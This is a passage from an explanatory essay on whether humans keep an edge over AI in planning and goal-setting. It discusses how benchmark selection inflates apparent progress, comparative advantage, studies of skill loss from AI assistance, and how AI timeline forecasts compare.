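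The office and research tasks are better evidence of a remaining human lead, because people do them routinely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% between March and October. Success varied greatly with the type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise Epoch's trial of its own work, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

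### How the choice of tests distorts the picture

Test designers usually look for tasks that machines fail, since they learn nothing from a test that every system passes. They also prefer tasks that a program can score. A hypothetical example with 100 kinds of task shows how these habits affect the results.

| Kind of task | Number | Machines can do in January | Machines can do in December |
|---|---|---|---|
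| Already easy for machines | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard for machines, easy to score | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Hard for machines, hard to score | 15 | 0 | 0 |

If a designer builds a test from the 25 tasks in the middle row, the score will rise from 0% to 80% in a year. Across all 100 tasks, the number machines can do has risen from 60 to 80, which is real progress but a much smaller gain. The test also leaves out the 15 tasks on which machines have made no progress. Someone who reads only the test results could conclude that machines are improving at everything as fast as they improved on the test.

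Developers can widen this difference by training on whatever they can score. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason for the rapid gains in mathematics. Because of this bias, scores for high-level logical control are most informative about keeping to a stated rule and least informative about choosing a worthwhile goal.

### Why a human lead might last

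Humans can keep a lead by being cheaper, even after machines are able to do the work. According to an Epoch report described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But users tend to switch to stronger models and give them more to do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Humans' cost advantage is therefore likely to last longest in jobs that need the best model for many hours.

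Scarce data may matter more for control. Suppose a company makes two major strategic decisions a year and learns five years later whether each was right. After 20 years it knows the results of only 30 decisions, and many other things will have affected those results. Erdil expects such shortages to be particularly severe in senior management. Scarcity might keep machines poor at these decisions, but managers have the same 30 cases to learn from. They keep a lead only if they learn more from each case or know something that was never recorded.

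Some goals have to come from people because they concern what people want. A bookkeeper's employer may prefer simple accounts to a slightly lower tax bill, and reasoning about tax won't reveal this. A machine could ask him, or predict his answer from earlier choices, but he would still be the authority on his own preferences. This limit could survive any improvement in machines, which would give people a permanent part in setting goals without making them better at planning how to reach them.

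### Comparative advantage

Economists offer a reason to expect people to keep working even if machines become better at everything. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it. Suppose a firm has one machine and one bookkeeper, with these invented outputs:

| | Accounts reconciled per hour | Disputes settled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
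| Bookkeeper | 5 | 4 |

The machine is better than the bookkeeper at both settling disputes and reconciling accounts. But each dispute takes the machine as long as reconciling five accounts, while each dispute takes the bookkeeper only as long as reconciling one and a quarter. If the firm has four disputes to settle each hour, the machine could settle them in 12 minutes and reconcile 80 accounts in the rest of the hour while the bookkeeper reconciles five, for a total of 85. If she settles the disputes instead, the machine can reconcile 100 accounts, so the firm gains 15 accounts an hour even though she is slower at settling disputes.

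This argument holds only if the machine's time is scarce. If the firm can buy more, it can replace an hour of the bookkeeper's work on disputes with 12 more minutes of machine time.

| Price of a machine hour | Machine cost of four disputes |
|---|---|
| £100 | £20 |
| £10 | £2 |
| £1 | 20p |

If the machine costs £100 an hour, the firm would pay her up to £20 an hour. If it costs £10, the firm would pay her no more than £2, which is too little to live on. She would still have a comparative advantage in disputes, but it would no longer keep her in the job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of computing capacity added each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Demand may grow even faster, which would keep machine time scarce for longer.

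Comparative advantage is also not evidence that people are better at a task. In the example, people settle the disputes even though the machine settles five times as many in an hour.

### Whether people get worse

The boundary can also move because people change. In the largest recent set of controlled experiments, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, MIT and UCLA randomly assigned 1,222 people to work with or without GPT-5, on mathematics or reading comprehension, and then took the assistant away. According to Nachez, in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, people who had used it solved 57% of the later problems, compared with 73% for the others, and were nearly twice as likely to give up. Persistence is part of holding to a goal, so this result bears directly on control.

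The effect appeared after only about ten minutes with the assistant, so a lasting loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. Those who worked alone had more practice. People who have just lost a helpful tool may also be less willing to try, and might recover within an hour. The experiments show that using AI can lower performance immediately afterwards, but they don't show what happens over years.

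Other trials suggest that the effect depends on how people use the tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely removed the harm. In a smaller trial at Anthropic in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain concepts did better than people who had it do the work.

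The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), provides weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found less connectivity between regions in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for the session that swapped the conditions. Critics, including Milan Stankovic and colleagues, objected to the small sample and to how the researchers analysed and reported the recordings. Lower brain activity during an easier task also doesn't mean that people have lost ability.

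Experienced workers might lose skills too, though the evidence is less controlled. At four clinics in Poland, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months could have contributed to the drop. If such losses are real and lasting, a machine could overtake people without improving, so forecasters should state whether the people in their human baseline usually work with AI.

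### What forecasters disagree about

Published forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because their definitions of it differ. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asks about two levels of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Metaculus dates below are from July 2026, and the institute's are from its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

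| Forecasters | What one system, or AI in general, must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a basic Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a long, adversarial Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
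| Experts | The same | 2050 |

The model car requirement means that clumsy robots could delay the 2032 date even if machines had already overtaken people at planning. The institute's standard leaves out physical work but requires success in every other occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay its dates for years. Those dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median would be later. Neither organisation asks about high-level logical control separately.

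In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems match the best programmers at a leading AI company in early 2027, at greater speed and lower cost, and then speed up AI research itself. The project bases its forecasts on trends such as METR's time horizons and on estimates of how much faster research would go. The forecasts would be too early if research depends more on judgement or slow experiments than on code. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace.

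Forecasts of particular test scores have more often been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of at least 90% by the end of the year. Astra scored 97.6% in September.

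The Brier score measures such errors by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 4% forecast scores (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. One bad score could be chance, and this was a small market that used play money. An earlier market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, at one point gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10% and 20%, and it was 19%. Epoch's projection that models would reach 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026 also did well. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% that June, though on the corrected problems.

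Forecasts about machines replacing human work as a whole have a history of the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both errors are possible because a machine can master a well-defined test long before it can do every part of a job. A forecaster could repeat Simon's mistake by extending the FrontierMath record to the whole of management, or Epoch's by expecting the next mathematics test to last for decades.
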